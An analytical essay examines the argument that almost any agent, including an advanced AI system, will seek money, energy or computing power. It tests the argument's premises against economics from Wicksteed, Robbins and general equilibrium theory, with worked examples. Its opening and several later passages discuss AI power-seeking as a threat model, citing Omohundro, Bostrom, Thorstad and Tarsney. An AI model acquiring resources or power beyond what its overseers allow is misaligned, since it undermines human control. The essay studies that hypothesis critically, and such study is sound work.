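# Scarcity, Competing Ends and the Argument That Almost Any Agent Will Seek Resources

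## The resource argument and the economic ideas it uses

The resource argument holds that an agent with almost any goal will try to acquire resources, such as money, energy, matter or computing power, because they help achieve almost any goal. An agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal, such as a person, a firm or a machine. The argument is best known from writing on artificial intelligence (AI). *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, applied it to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Later writers have used it to argue that an advanced AI system could become dangerous without a dangerous goal.

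Part of the resource argument's appeal is that it would allow predictions from very little information. As Tarsney (2025) explains the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's ultimate goals could still predict some of the steps it will take toward them.

Economists developed most of the ideas in the argument to describe people. Wicksteed (1910) began *The Commonsense of Political Economy*, his attempt to explain markets from everyday experience, with a mother running a house on limited money. Her decisions about milk, tea and chickens are enough to introduce the concepts the argument needs.

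### One household

Each day the housekeeper takes in milk for the baby, the older children and the afternoon tea, with a little for the cat. An *end*, which writers on AI usually call a final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. A *means* is anything that helps to reach an end. The baby's health is an end for her, and both the milk and the pennies that buy it are means to that end. Earning those pennies is an *instrumental goal*, a goal she pursues only because it helps to reach an end.

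*Scarcity* is having too little of a means to meet fully all the ends it could serve. It depends on what people want as much as on the amount available. Wicksteed imagined a day when the family dog eats poison and someone remembers that the remedy is to dose him with milk. The jug holds as much as it did at breakfast, but milk is now much scarcer, so even the baby may get less and the cat will probably get none. Scarcity also applies to attention, which Wicksteed counted among the things a mother has to share out and can waste. Robbins later built his 1932 definition of economics on this relation between ends and scarce means, and Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, says it is still the most widely used definition of the subject.

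An agent that uses a scarce means for one thing gives up using it for another, even if no money changes hands. Economists call the best alternative given up the *opportunity cost*. Suppose the housekeeper wants to give some neighbours supper. A pair of chickens costs six shillings, and six pounds of cod would do nearly as well. If cod is sixpence a pound, the fish costs three shillings, so choosing chicken means giving up whatever else the other three shillings would buy. If cod is tenpence a pound, the fish costs five shillings, so choosing chicken means giving up only one shilling's worth of other things. The price of the chickens is the same in both cases, but the change in the price of cod may well change her decision.

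How much the housekeeper gives up also depends on how much she already has. The *marginal value* of a means is the gain from one more unit of it. Wicksteed supposed that she buys seven pounds of tea a month at two shillings a pound, and he invented figures for what each successive pound is worth to her.

| Pound of tea in the month | Worth of that pound (shillings) | Worth of all the tea so far (shillings) |
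|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23 | 23 |
| 2nd | 17 | 40 |
| 3rd | 12 | 52 |
| 4th | 8 | 60 |
| 5th | 5 | 65 |
| 6th | 3 | 68 |
| 7th | 2 | 70 |

She stops at seven pounds of tea because an eighth would be worth less to her than the two shillings it costs. She pays 14 shillings in total, but would have paid 70 rather than go without the tea.

The last column is close to what economists call a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If shillings stand in for utility and *u*(*n*) is the number for *n* pounds of tea, the marginal value of the *n*th pound is *u*(*n*) − *u*(*n* − 1). For the third pound, that is 52 − 40, or 12. The numbers represent only the agent's preferences. They need not measure pleasure, and they can cover a child's violin lessons or a gift to famine relief as well as tea.

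Not every agent has a utility function. Wicksteed described a man who would take a knife over a shilling and a shilling over a certain pamphlet, but the pamphlet over the knife. No set of utility numbers fits his preferences, because the knife's number would have to be higher than the shilling's, the shilling's higher than the pamphlet's, and the pamphlet's higher than the knife's. Wicksteed presumed that nobody's preferences are completely free of such inconsistencies. Tarsney assumes agents that always maximize their expected utility. He admits that this is a substantive assumption, though it is the usual one in writing on AI safety.

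The housekeeper can also use marginal value to decide how to divide the milk. She should compare the good done by the last thimbleful each member of the household gets, even though the baby's first thimbleful matters far more than anyone else's. If the cat's last thimbleful does less good than one more would do for the children, she should move some milk from the cat to the children, and keep adjusting until the last thimbleful does equal good in every use. She can decide how much milk to buy in the same way. At fourpence a quart, a half-pint costs a penny, so she should buy milk until the last half-pint is worth as much to her as anything else she could buy with the penny.

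### Four premises

In its simplest form, the resource argument is that an agent will try to get more resources because they would help it get more of whatever it wants.

That is a large step to take in two sentences. Filling it in takes four premises:

1. Ends compete for scarce means.
2. No finite amount of means satisfies all of the agent's wants.
3. Some means serve almost any end.
4. Acquiring more of those means is worth what it costs.

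Each of them can fail while the other three hold, and the conclusion then fails too.

Take competition between ends first. A household with endless wants would still never lay in a stock of something that came free in any quantity, as air usually does. Air is a good reminder that importance has little to do with it. Its total value to the family is beyond price, yet its marginal value is zero, because breathing in the kitchen takes nothing away from the nursery. (Wicksteed noted that a mine-owner, who has to pay for ventilation, thinks about air quite differently.)

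The premise has to be read broadly to cover machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. This system has no competing ends, but it could still use its energy either to run the computers it has or to build better ones. Competing uses like these are enough to make a means scarce, even for an agent with a single end.

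Next, suppose that £100 a year would satisfy every want the household has. If it has £90, it will look for another £10 and then stop. Without the premise that no finite stock can satisfy every want, the resource argument implies only that an agent will seek resources until it has enough, which may happen quite soon.

This premise is compatible with falling marginal value, because the worth of each extra pound of tea could shrink forever without reaching zero, and more tea would then always be slightly better. The premise would fail for an agent that had only *satiable goals*, which a finite amount of resources can meet in full. An *open-ended goal* is one that more resources can always advance further. Wicksteed, summarizing the economist William Stanley Jevons, allowed for both, saying that some wants can be completely satisfied and others only gradually relieved. Having enough of one good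 also doesn't mean having enough of everything. When the housekeeper "would not take any more at a gift", the marginal value of milk to her is zero, but she can still spend the penny on bread. Money loses its value to her only when every want it can serve is satisfied. Economists usually rule this out by assuming *local non-satiation*, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods there is another that the agent prefers.

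The third premise makes it possible to predict what agents will seek without knowing their ends. If milk could be bought only with milk tokens and violin lessons only with music tokens, a thirsty family and a musical one would seek different tokens. Both might be as greedy as the argument requires, but there would be no single resource that both could be expected to want. Money solves this problem for households, within limits, because it is a *generalized means*, one that serves a very wide range of ends. For agents in general, the candidates are things like energy and computing power. Tarsney is sympathetic to the argument but says that it takes quite a bit of idealization to assume that such resources help with *any* end.

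An agent that could use more resources may still have reason not to seek them, because getting them takes time and effort. A housekeeper who would be glad of another shilling will not go out to earn it if the evening at home is worth more to her. Among the alternatives to spending money, Wicksteed listed not only saving it but "simply not earning it at all", and using the time for public work, private tastes or relief from strain. He made a related point about reserves. A dog might eat poison on any day of the year, but it is bad economy to buy milk as a remedy every morning as though he certainly would. Bostrom accepts the same qualification for machines, since agents without the technology to gather resources easily may often find that gathering more is not worth the effort.

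### Dividing, benefiting and acquiring

Discussions of scarcity often conflate three claims about an agent: that it must divide what it has, that it would benefit from having more, and that it will act to get more.

The housekeeper must divide her milk because several ends compete for it, but that competition does not determine whether she can get more. In the country, as Wicksteed remarked, no more milk may be available for hours, and she can then respond to the emergency with the dog only by dividing what is in the jug.

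If milk is scarce in a household today, another pint would do some good there. But this does not show that a hundredth pint would do any good, or that a different household would have any use for the first. The argument therefore works for unlimited amounts only if wants never run out, and it extends to almost any agent only if the means in question serve almost any end.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the step from benefit to action. He separates the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goals (Goal Realization) from the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things (Goal Pursuit). Money, for example, would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

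The premise about cost seems to cover the bank already. If robbing it would damage other things that Thorstad values, then the money isn't worth taking, and the resource argument doesn't imply that he would rob it. But this defense weakens the argument, because it means that nobody can tell whether acquisition is worthwhile without knowing what else the agent cares about, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge. The argument works best for agents with few other ends for acquisition to damage, such as the pi-calculating machine.

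Thorstad notes that most people, himself included, hope to be paid every month, but far fewer pursue wealth or power at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Evidence that agents seek resources therefore does not show that they seek them without limit, since an agent may want only a little more than it has.

### From households to machines

Wicksteed and Robbins were describing people and the markets in which people trade. Wicksteed rejected the "Economic Man" of older textbooks, who had only a few motives. He wanted to take people as they are, with selfish and unselfish purposes mixed together, and he treated economic relations as a means of serving whatever purposes they have. Because his kind of economics was neutral about ends, it was easy to apply to other kinds of agents, though Omohundro and Bostrom did so only about a century later. A housekeeper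 has many ends that limit one another, and she gets tired. Observing households cannot show whether an artificial agent has anything comparable, because that depends on how its makers build and train it.

Three ideas from economics bear directly on the argument's premises: Robbins's definition of economics, the assumption that people always want more, and the account of money as a means to almost any end. The human evidence comes from taxi drivers, lottery winners, foragers who stop when they have enough, and comparisons between the wealth people say they want and the wealth they accumulate. Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis about resources are the two main arguments that applied these economic ideas to machines.

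## Robbins's 1932 definition of economics

In October 1920, Lionel Robbins went to his first economics lecture at the London School of Economics (LSE). The lecturer gave three definitions of the subject and, as Howson recounts, Robbins eventually rejected them all. The one he argued with most came from Edwin Cannan, the school's professor of political economy, who held that economists explain the general causes of people's *material welfare*. Robbins taught something close to it in 1926–27, telling first-year students that it was "probably as good as any other", but he later wrote "No No" in the margin of his notes.

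Having to teach army officers a course on the economics of war helped change Robbins's mind. Cannan had called the subject "a contradiction in terms", apparently because war does not cause material welfare, yet Robbins relied heavily on the economics he had learned as a student to teach it. By the end of 1928 he had his own definition, which he published in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932).

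### The trouble with "material welfare"

Robbins tested Cannan's definition against the theory of wages, which all economists regard as part of their subject. Some wages pay for work that adds to material welfare, such as collecting sewage, while others pay for work that he wrote has "not the remotest bearing" on it, such as playing in an orchestra. But musicians and sewage collectors both sell their services, and the same theory explains what each earns. The definition still fails if we look at what workers buy instead of what they produce, since they may spend their wages on bread or on a seat at the theatre.

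Economists had already given up a similar distinction, between productive and unproductive labour. Adam Smith classed opera singers, churchmen, physicians and the sovereign as unproductive because their labour leaves no lasting object behind. Later economists, led by Cannan, decided that labour is productive if people value the result. Robbins found it curious that the same economists still defined economics in material terms.

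Cannan's definition looks most plausible for someone who lives alone, so Robbins considered Robinson Crusoe. Crusoe is pursuing material welfare when he digs potatoes, but not when he talks to his parrot. Suppose a ship rescues him and he then talks to the parrot on stage for a living. The conversations are no more material than before, but they earn him an income, which he can spend on potatoes or philosophy.

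Robbins thought that Cannan's definition faced a "crushing" objection even in the case of Crusoe on his island. Crusoe has only twenty-four hours in a day, so spending time with the parrot leaves him less for the potatoes. Deciding how to divide his time between "economic" and "non-economic" activities is an economic problem, but Cannan's definition places half of it outside economics. Robbins had written about the choice between income and leisure in a 1930 article on effort.

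Robbins defined economics as the study of human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". On this definition, economists study an aspect of behaviour rather than a special kind of activity. Growing potatoes and writing philosophy both have an economic aspect whenever they require someone to give up something else they wanted. All such cases involve scarcity, an idea that Robbins said followed naturally from the work of Wicksteed and the Austrian economists.

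### When an agent has to choose

In 1932 Robbins gave three reasons why an isolated man has to choose between income and leisure. The man wants both, he doesn't have enough of either to satisfy him fully, and he can use his time either to increase his income or to take more leisure.

In the second edition of the *Essay*, published in 1935, Robbins added that the ends must differ in importance. Otherwise, he wrote, the agent would be like the fabled ass that cannot move because two bundles of hay attract it equally. He explained in a footnote that he had left this condition out of the first edition because it might seem an unnecessary refinement.

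His first instinct was arguably better. Someone with ten hours and two equally important ends can give five hours to each. Even an ass that must choose between two equal bundles of hay loses nothing by taking either. But an agent does need a consistent way of ranking its options, which Wicksteed's man with the knife, the shilling and the pamphlet did not have.

Robbins also described cases in which his conditions fail. The simplest is complete satisfaction, in which someone wants two things, has ample time and means for both, and has no other use for the time or the means. Such a person has several ends but nothing to economise. Free air, which Wicksteed also discussed, is a smaller exception.

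Robbins also allowed that there might be living creatures with ends so limited that every good would be free to them, and his definition doesn't rule them out. He said only that scarcity is "an almost ubiquitous condition of human behaviour", which is an observation about people. The definition doesn't show that other agents also have more uses for their means than those means can cover, so anyone who claims that scarcity applies to them has to show this separately.

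Robbins treated biblical manna as an exception for a different reason. It may have been scarce, but if the people who received it could neither trade it nor keep it for later, they had no decision to make about its use. He therefore denied that it had an economic aspect.

The resource argument doesn't exclude manna as easily as Robbins's definition does, because an agent can benefit from more of a means that it never has to divide between ends. Hungry people would have been glad of more manna, even if they had nothing to decide about the manna they already had. If getting more manna takes work, ends do compete, because the hours spent gathering it have other uses. But manna fails a different premise of the resource argument, because it has only one use and so isn't a generalized means.

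The definition is harder to apply to an agent with only one end. Robbins imagined Crusoe with a small stock of wood that he can't replace. If Crusoe wants the wood only for one fire, he can decide how to use it just by knowing how to make fires. If he also wants a fence around his cabin, he has to decide how much wood to burn and how much to build with, and skill at making fires or fences won't settle that. Robbins called making the fire a problem of technique, and dividing the wood between the fire and the fence a problem of economy.

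Two footnotes in the second edition bring Bostrom's machine for calculating the decimals of pi much closer to economics, although by this standard it might seem to have only technical problems. In one, Robbins wrote that using the same sort of means for the same sort of end at different times counts as putting them to alternative uses. The machine faces such a choice between running its computers and building better ones, since the better ones would produce their digits later. In the other, he allowed that the "ends" in his definition may all be steps toward a single ultimate end, such as the greatest possible satisfaction. Calculating and building can then be competing ends in his sense, even though the machine's only ultimate goal is to produce digits.

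### One theory for any goal

Robbins insisted that economics is "entirely neutral between ends". To illustrate this, he described a community devoted to sensual pleasure that is converted to asceticism by a preacher like Savonarola, the fifteenth-century Florentine friar. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist needs no new concepts to describe the change, because dividing the day between prayer and good works is the same sort of problem as dividing it between orgies and sleep.

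Robbins's definition doesn't depend on an agent's surroundings either. Most economists were interested in markets, where he thought economic analysis was most useful, but he called exchange a "technical incident" subsidiary to scarcity. He thought the same principles of choice applied to a man alone on an island and to the executive of a communist society. (The economic historian Karl Polanyi later objected that scarcity in this sense describes market societies rather than human life in general.) Because the theory doesn't require markets or particular tastes, it is easy to extend to agents that aren't human.

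But a theory that applies to every goal need not predict the same behaviour for every goal. The townspeople bid for vineyards before the preacher arrived and for quarries afterwards. Robbins took people's ends as given and asked what followed from them, whereas the resource argument requires that much the same thing follow from almost any ends. That depends on the separate premise that some means serve almost any end, which Robbins's neutrality about ends does not support.

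Robbins was neutral about people's ends, but he recognized that they can conflict. The economist Josiah Stamp wanted to save old buildings, and his railway company had decided not to demolish a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham to make room for sidings. Stamp argued that attention to beauty would increase economic welfare in the long run. Robbins sympathized with the aim but not with the reasoning. He wrote that the choice is sometimes "either bread or a lily", and a person who chooses the lily shouldn't expect it to bring more bread.

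Critics have doubted that Robbins's approach is as neutral as he thought. Witztum (2011), in *Ethics and the Science of Economics*, argues that Robbins ignored people's ends by concentrating on how to minimize costs, and that this implicitly introduces another end, maximizing wealth or means. If so, the resource argument may be circular, because its premises would already include the claim that agents want as many means as possible.

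The objection is partly right. Saving an hour is worthwhile only for someone who has something else to do with it, so an economist who treats every saving as an improvement is assuming that people always have another use for what they save. Robbins himself did not believe that people want unlimited means. He wrote that only the miser, "the psychological monstrosity", desires an infinite accumulation of money. Witztum also concedes that means-ends analysis does not inherently imply maximizing wealth. An economist can avoid the problem by writing down the agent's ends and checking whether more means would advance them.

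Witztum also objects that Robbins assumed competitive markets would coordinate people's actions whatever their ends were, which leaves out coordination through cooperation. This is a serious point about societies, but it has less bearing on what a single agent would gain from having more resources.

Colander gives a more sympathetic reading in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?* He argues that Robbins was only describing what economists did in the scientific part of their work, and wanted them to make value judgments in the applied part, which Robbins called political economy. The preface to the second edition supports this reading, since Robbins agreed there with one of his critics that an economist who is only an economist, and not a genius at it, is "a pretty poor fish".

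### Ten hours and two ends

Robbins gave the example of someone who wants to be both a philosopher and a mathematician but can't learn fast enough to do both completely. Having to divide their time between the two can give this person a reason to want more of it.

Suppose that a student has ten hours a week for study. She values *x* hours of philosophy at 2√*x* and *y* hours of mathematics at √*y*, so she wants to make

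2√*x* + √*y*

as large as possible, with *x* + *y* = 10. The marginal value of each subject falls as she does more of it. Her first hour of philosophy is worth 2, for example, and her second adds only about 0.83.

The table gives the total value of several ways of dividing the ten hours. The last two columns give the value per hour of a little more time on each subject, which is 1/√*x* for philosophy and 1/(2√*y*) for mathematics.

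| Hours of philosophy | Hours of mathematics | Total value | A little more philosophy | A little more mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.71 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 7.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1 | 7.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If she starts with five hours of each, a little more philosophy is worth twice as much to her as a little more mathematics, so she should move some time to philosophy. If she starts with nine hours of philosophy and one of mathematics, she should move time the other way. She can't improve on eight hours and two, because a little more time is then worth the same in either subject. (To find this split directly, set 1/√*x* equal to 1/(2√*y*), which gives *x* = 4*y*.)

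The *equimarginal rule* is that an agent should divide a means so that the last unit does equal good in every use that gets any. Wicksteed's housekeeper followed it when she divided the milk. The rule allows some uses to get nothing. On the day the dog ate poison, even the cat's first thimbleful of milk was probably worth less than another thimbleful for the dog.

Suppose the student finds an eleventh hour. Her best split becomes 8.8 hours and 2.2, and the total value rises from 7.07 to 7.42, a gain of about 0.35. This nearly matches the figure in the row for eight hours and two, with a small difference because a whole hour is a fairly large addition. Since a little more time is worth the same in philosophy as in mathematics, it is worth that much to her overall. Economists call this figure the *shadow price* of the constraint, the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the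 constraint loosens. In general, the best use of *T* hours is worth √(5*T*), and at ten hours that total is rising by 0.354 per hour.

The solution to the student's problem of dividing ten hours also gives the value of an extra hour. That value comes entirely from what she could do with the hour in philosophy and mathematics, so we don't need to assume that she wants time for its own sake. This partly answers Witztum. The same reasoning applies to any agent with unmet ends and a means that can advance them, whatever those ends are.

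How much of the extra means the agent will seek depends on what it must give up to get them. The figure of 0.35 is useful only when compared with other values on the same scale, since doubling every value in the example would double it without changing any of the student's decisions. She should give up something worth 0.2 to her to free an hour, but not something worth 0.5.

Her goals are open-ended, because 2√*x* and √*y* rise without limit. Even with 1,000 hours (more than a week contains, but the same calculation would work for money), another hour would be worth about 0.035. Yet if she must give up 0.2 in value for every extra hour, she will stop at a little over 31 hours, when another hour is worth only 0.2. Even wants that can never be fully met don't lead to unlimited acquisition if she must give up a fixed amount for each extra unit and each is worth less than the last.

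If her goals could be fully satisfied, she would eventually stop seeking more hours, even if she could get them without giving anything up, like the household that needed only £100 a year. For example, eight hours of philosophy and four of mathematics might satisfy her completely. With only ten hours, she would be short of time in exactly Robbins's sense, but once she had twelve, a thirteenth would be worth nothing to her.

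### How "scarce means" became "unlimited wants"

Economists were slow to accept Robbins's definition. The first edition received many reviews, which Howson says were often very critical. By Robbins's own account, though, public criticism concentrated on a later chapter, in which he denied that economists could scientifically compare the satisfactions of different people. Backhouse and Medema (2009) found in *Defining economics* that the definition took around three decades to win acceptance, and that significant dissent remained even then.

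Backhouse said in an interview, Singh's *Roger Backhouse On Robbins, Keynes, Samuelson*, that economists writing in academic journals increasingly embraced the definition in the 1960s. Other social scientists were also taking up ideas of rational choice and optimization then, though he thought it hard to establish what caused what. Backhouse and Medema point out that economists could use the definition to justify both narrowing their theory to constrained maximization, the kind of problem the student solved with her ten hours, and extending that theory to other social sciences, since any behaviour might involve scarce means.

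Economists don't all agree on Robbins's definition, although Howson describes it as the most widely used. In *Retrospectives*, Backhouse and Medema (2009) surveyed introductory textbooks and found that they variously defined economics as the study of the economy, of coordination, of the effects of scarcity, of choice and of human behaviour. Colander thinks that the model of a rational, maximizing agent no longer unites the subject.

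Many authors who adopted the definition also changed it. WEAll's *What exactly is economics*, a collection of textbook definitions, includes both the original and altered versions. Walter Nicholson and Christopher Snyder's 2008 textbook stays close to Robbins, referring to scarce resources and "alternative uses". David Besanko and Ronald Braeutigam's 2011 textbook defines economics as the study of allocating limited resources to satisfy "unlimited human wants". In another recent textbook, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues write that scarcity exists because wants are unlimited.

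Needs dropped out of the discussion at least several decades ago. In *On Need, Wants, Resources and Limits*, O'Boyle (1993) called unlimited wants the conventional wisdom, and noted that 35 years earlier Paul Samuelson, who wrote a leading textbook, had still explicitly linked people's wants to their needs. That would date the change to some time after the late 1950s, roughly when Robbins's definition was becoming popular.

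Schmidt points out in *The scarcity definition of economics revisited* that Robbins wrote about alternative uses and did not claim that wants are unlimited. In the passage leading up to the definition, Robbins used the word unlimited for the "means of gratification" that people lack, not for their wants. He could hardly have treated complete satisfaction as a possible exception if he had thought endless wants were part of what scarcity means. Some later readers still attribute the stronger claim to him. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, writes that for Robbins and most economists after him, scarcity arises from the opposition between "endless wants and limited means".

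If wants are unlimited and means are finite, some wants must go unmet. But wants can also go unmet when they are limited, as they do for the student who has ten hours and would be satisfied with twelve. Only the textbook version implies that scarcity will continue however rich people become. It also supplies the second premise of the resource argument, that no finite amount of means satisfies all of an agent's wants. Someone starting from Robbins's definition would have to establish that premise separately.

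It isn't clear that economists believe the stronger claim. When the social psychologist Paul Bain submitted a paper on the subject to an economics journal, the chief editor, a professor of economics, rejected it and replied that the number of economists "seriously believing in literal non-satiation is very, very small". In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain concludes that textbook authors are misleading their students, and suggests they do so because insatiable wants make endless economic growth seem natural. One editor's remark is weak evidence about the motives of a whole profession, and textbook authors may just be using "unlimited" as an approximation of "more than people can have at present". But if "unlimited wants" is only a convenient approximation for people, it can't be treated as an established fact about agents in general.

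Schmidt argues that people's wants for goods always have limits, but that in a market economy the desire for money is unlimited. Robbins would have disagreed, because he thought that people normally want money only for what they can buy with it, now or later. On his view, someone who had no unmet wants and expected none would have no reason to want more money.

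## The assumption that people always want more

Economists can write loosely about unlimited wants in a textbook, but to prove theorems they have to state exactly what they assume. Their usual assumption, local non-satiation, doesn't require anyone to want more of any particular thing. Yet it guarantees that a larger budget always makes a consumer better off, which is the closest that economic theory comes to the resource argument.

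### From strong to weak

Economists call a list of amounts, one for each good, a *bundle*. If Wicksteed's housekeeper buys only tea and milk, (*x*, *y*) stands for a bundle of *x* pounds of tea and *y* quarts of milk. *Classical Demand Theory*, a set of lecture notes for advanced students, defines three conditions that her preferences might meet.

Her preferences are *strongly monotone* if she always prefers a bundle with more of one good and no less of the other. A utility of *x* + *y* meets this condition, because any extra tea or milk raises the total.

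They are *monotone* if she always prefers a bundle with more of both goods. Suppose that she cares only about tea, so that her utility is just *x*. She prefers any bundle with more of both, since it contains more tea. But she is indifferent between (1, 2) and (1, 3), so her preferences are not strongly monotone. (Usage varies. Barten and Böhm (1982), in *Consumer Theory*, use "monotonic" for the stronger condition.)

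Her preferences are *locally non-satiated* if, for every bundle and every distance, however small, there is another bundle within that distance that she prefers. Monotone preferences are always locally non-satiated, because adding a tiny amount of every good is an improvement. But locally non-satiated preferences need not be monotone. Suppose that her utility is *x* − |1 − *y*|, so she wants as much tea as possible but exactly one quart of milk, perhaps because any more would go sour. Her preferences are locally non-satiated because a little more tea always makes her better off. But she prefers (1, 1), which has a utility of 1, to (1.5, 2), which contains more of both goods but has a utility of only 0.5.

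An agent can even meet the condition of local nonsatiation by wanting less of something, as long as it can always get rid of a little more. Jehle (2002), in *Question about local non satiation*, discussed an agent with utility −(*x* + *y*), which dislikes both goods. It can improve on any bundle except (0, 0) by giving up some of what it has. At (0, 0) it has nothing to give up, so it is satiated and fails the condition there.

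### Where general equilibrium theory uses it

General equilibrium theorists study whether one set of prices can balance supply and demand in every market at once. Léon Walras wrote down the equations for this in the nineteenth century but could not show conclusively that they had a solution. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a solution exists under certain conditions. One condition is that no consumer has a "point of saturation", meaning that for any bundle a consumer could have, there is another that he or she prefers.

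Having no satiation point does not imply local non-satiation, because the nearest better bundle may be far from the current one. For example, a collector who values only complete sets of six teacups would always like another set, so he has no satiation point. But if he can afford nine cups, he may as well buy six and keep the rest of his money, because seven, eight or nine cups are no better than six.

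Arrow and Debreu excluded such collectors by also assuming that if a consumer prefers one bundle to another, any mixture of the two is better than the worse one. So if a better bundle exists, however distant, the consumer can improve by moving a tiny step towards it. The collector breaks the rule about mixtures, since seven cups are a mixture of six and twelve but no better than six. Debreu kept the non-satiation assumption in his 1959 book *Theory of Value*. Border (2000), in *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, restates the theorem from that book and notes that non-satiation and the mixture rule together imply local non-satiation.

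The theory needs this assumption because it implies that consumers spend everything they have, so the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what is for sale. Then, if no good is in shortage, only a good with a price of zero, such as air, can be in surplus. If some consumers leave money unspent, goods with positive prices may go unsold even though nothing is in short supply. Jehle describes local non-satiation as the weakest requirement that, together with continuity, ensures that consumers spend their whole budget.

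Arrow and Debreu also pointed out that their proof still works if consumers have satiation points, provided that nobody could reach one with the economy's present resources and technology. This weaker assumption is much easier to accept about people, but it is less useful for the resource argument when the agent might acquire far more than any consumer has today.

### Why a non-satiated consumer spends everything

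Suppose that tea costs *p* a pound and milk costs *q* a quart, both more than zero, and the housekeeper has a budget of *m*. Her preferences are locally non-satiated, and (*x*, *y*) is the best bundle she can afford. Then this bundle costs exactly *m*. To prove this by contradiction, assume that it costs less and leaves her with some amount *s* unspent.

1. If she changes each quantity by no more than *d*, her bill rises by at most *d*(*p* + *q*).
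2. Let *d* be *s*/(*p* + *q*). Her bill then rises by at most *s*, so she can afford every bundle within a distance *d* of (*x*, *y*).
3. By local non-satiation, she prefers at least one of those bundles to (*x*, *y*).
4. So there is a better bundle that she can afford, which contradicts the assumption that (*x*, *y*) was the best.

For example, if both prices are one shilling and she has three shillings left, she can afford any bundle with up to 1.5 more of each good, and at least one of these must be better than her current bundle. The same proof works for any number of goods, with the sum of all the prices in place of *p* + *q*.

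The result allows for saving. Arrow and Debreu count milk today and milk next year as different goods, so someone who saves for next year is buying next year's goods. Their consumers spend everything partly because the model covers their whole economic lives.

### A larger budget never hurts

Suppose the housekeeper's budget rises from *m* to *m*′ while prices stay the same. She can still afford every bundle she could afford before. If she wants nothing new, she can buy what she bought before and leave the extra money in the drawer. The best she can do with *m*′ is therefore at least as good as the best she could do with *m*.

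This half of the theorem holds whatever people want and however little, provided that they don't have to spend the money.

The other half does require local non-satiation. If the housekeeper bought her old bundle with the larger budget, she would have at least *m*′ − *m* left over. By the four steps above, she can then afford something she likes better, so the extra money makes her strictly better off, whether she wants tea, violin lessons or famine relief.

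This theorem is very close to the resource argument, but it assumes several of the argument's premises. Non-satiation means that wants are never fully met. Money serves almost any end because consumers in the model can buy every good at a fixed price. The extra money is free, so consumers never have to consider whether it is worth what they would give up to get it. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an agent that would benefit from more resources will try to get them, which is the step Thorstad attacks.

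The claim that more resources leave an agent no worse off applies to every agent, but it doesn't give any agent a reason to seek more. The part of the argument that supplies a motive applies only to non-satiated agents. Predicting that almost any agent will seek resources therefore requires showing separately that almost any agent is non-satiated.

The theorem also assumes that prices and other people's behaviour stay the same when the budget grows. This assumption is reasonable for one shopper, but less so for an agent large enough that others would respond to what it acquires.

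### A consumer who has enough

Suppose now that the housekeeper's utility is

−(*x* − 4)² − (*y* − 3)²

and that both prices are 1. Her ideal is four pounds of tea and three quarts of milk, which cost 7, and she is worse off with either more or less of each. The table shows what she buys with different budgets.

| Budget | Best bundle | Unspent | Utility | Value of a little more money, per unit |
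|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (2, 1) | 0 | −8 | 4 |
| 5 | (3, 2) | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 6 | (3.5, 2.5) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | (4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | (4, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 5, she is 2 short of the cost of her ideal. Because her utility falls with the square of each shortfall, she does best to buy one unit less of each good than her ideal. For any budget *m* from 1 to 7, her utility is −(7 − *m*)²/2, and it rises at a rate of 7 − *m* per unit of extra money. With a budget of 10, she buys her ideal and leaves 3 unspent.

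The larger budget doesn't hurt her, but only because she can leave some of it unspent. If she had to spend all 10, her best choice would be (5.5, 4.5), with a utility of −4.5, and she would be worse off than with a budget of 5.

If a consumer's wants are limited but a budget of 5 is too small to satisfy them, her purchases would look the same as those of someone who could never have enough. This is one reason to ask people directly how much they would want.

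An agent can also stop wanting more of a means even when its end has no limit. Won and Yannelis (2011), in *Equilibrium theory with satiable and non-ordered preferences*, describe investors who always prefer more wealth but can hold only risky assets. In a simplified version of their example, an investor with *x* units of one asset and *y* of another has a utility of 1.1*x* + 1.1*y* − ½(*x*² + *y*²), where 1.1*x* + 1.1*y* is the expected return and ½(*x*² + *y*²) is a penalty for risk. Doubling the holdings doubles the expected return but quadruples the penalty, so utility peaks, in this case at 1.1 units of each asset. The investor wants no more than that because there is no safe asset to put the rest of the wealth into.

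### When some people stop buying

Satiated consumers can leave an economy with no equilibrium. Suppose the housekeeper with the ideal of (4, 3) already owns 5 of each good. Her neighbour owns (3, 2) and has a utility of *x* times *y*, so he always wants more of both. If both prices are 1, she spends 7 of the 10 that her goods are worth, and he spends all of his 5. Together they buy goods worth 12 out of a total of 15, so some go unsold.

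Changing the prices doesn't help. She already owns more of each good than she wants, so at any prices she can afford her ideal amounts with money to spare. If the price of either good fell to zero to clear the surplus, her neighbour would want an unlimited amount of it.

Dreze and Aumann (1986), in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices*, fixed the theory by dividing the unspent money among the traders as *dividends*, which they add to their budgets. If the neighbour receives a dividend of 3, he has 8 to spend. At prices of 1 he buys four of each good, which is what the housekeeper leaves, so both markets clear.

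Dreze and Aumann thought this idea was too permissive by itself, because every *Pareto efficient* outcome is an equilibrium for some choice of prices and dividends. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could help one person without hurting another. To narrow the choice, they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for rewarding people according to their average contribution to the groups they might join. They proved that in markets with many small traders, the outcomes that follow this rule come from dividends that depend on the trades open to each person and not on the person's tastes. These dividends are higher for traders with more options.

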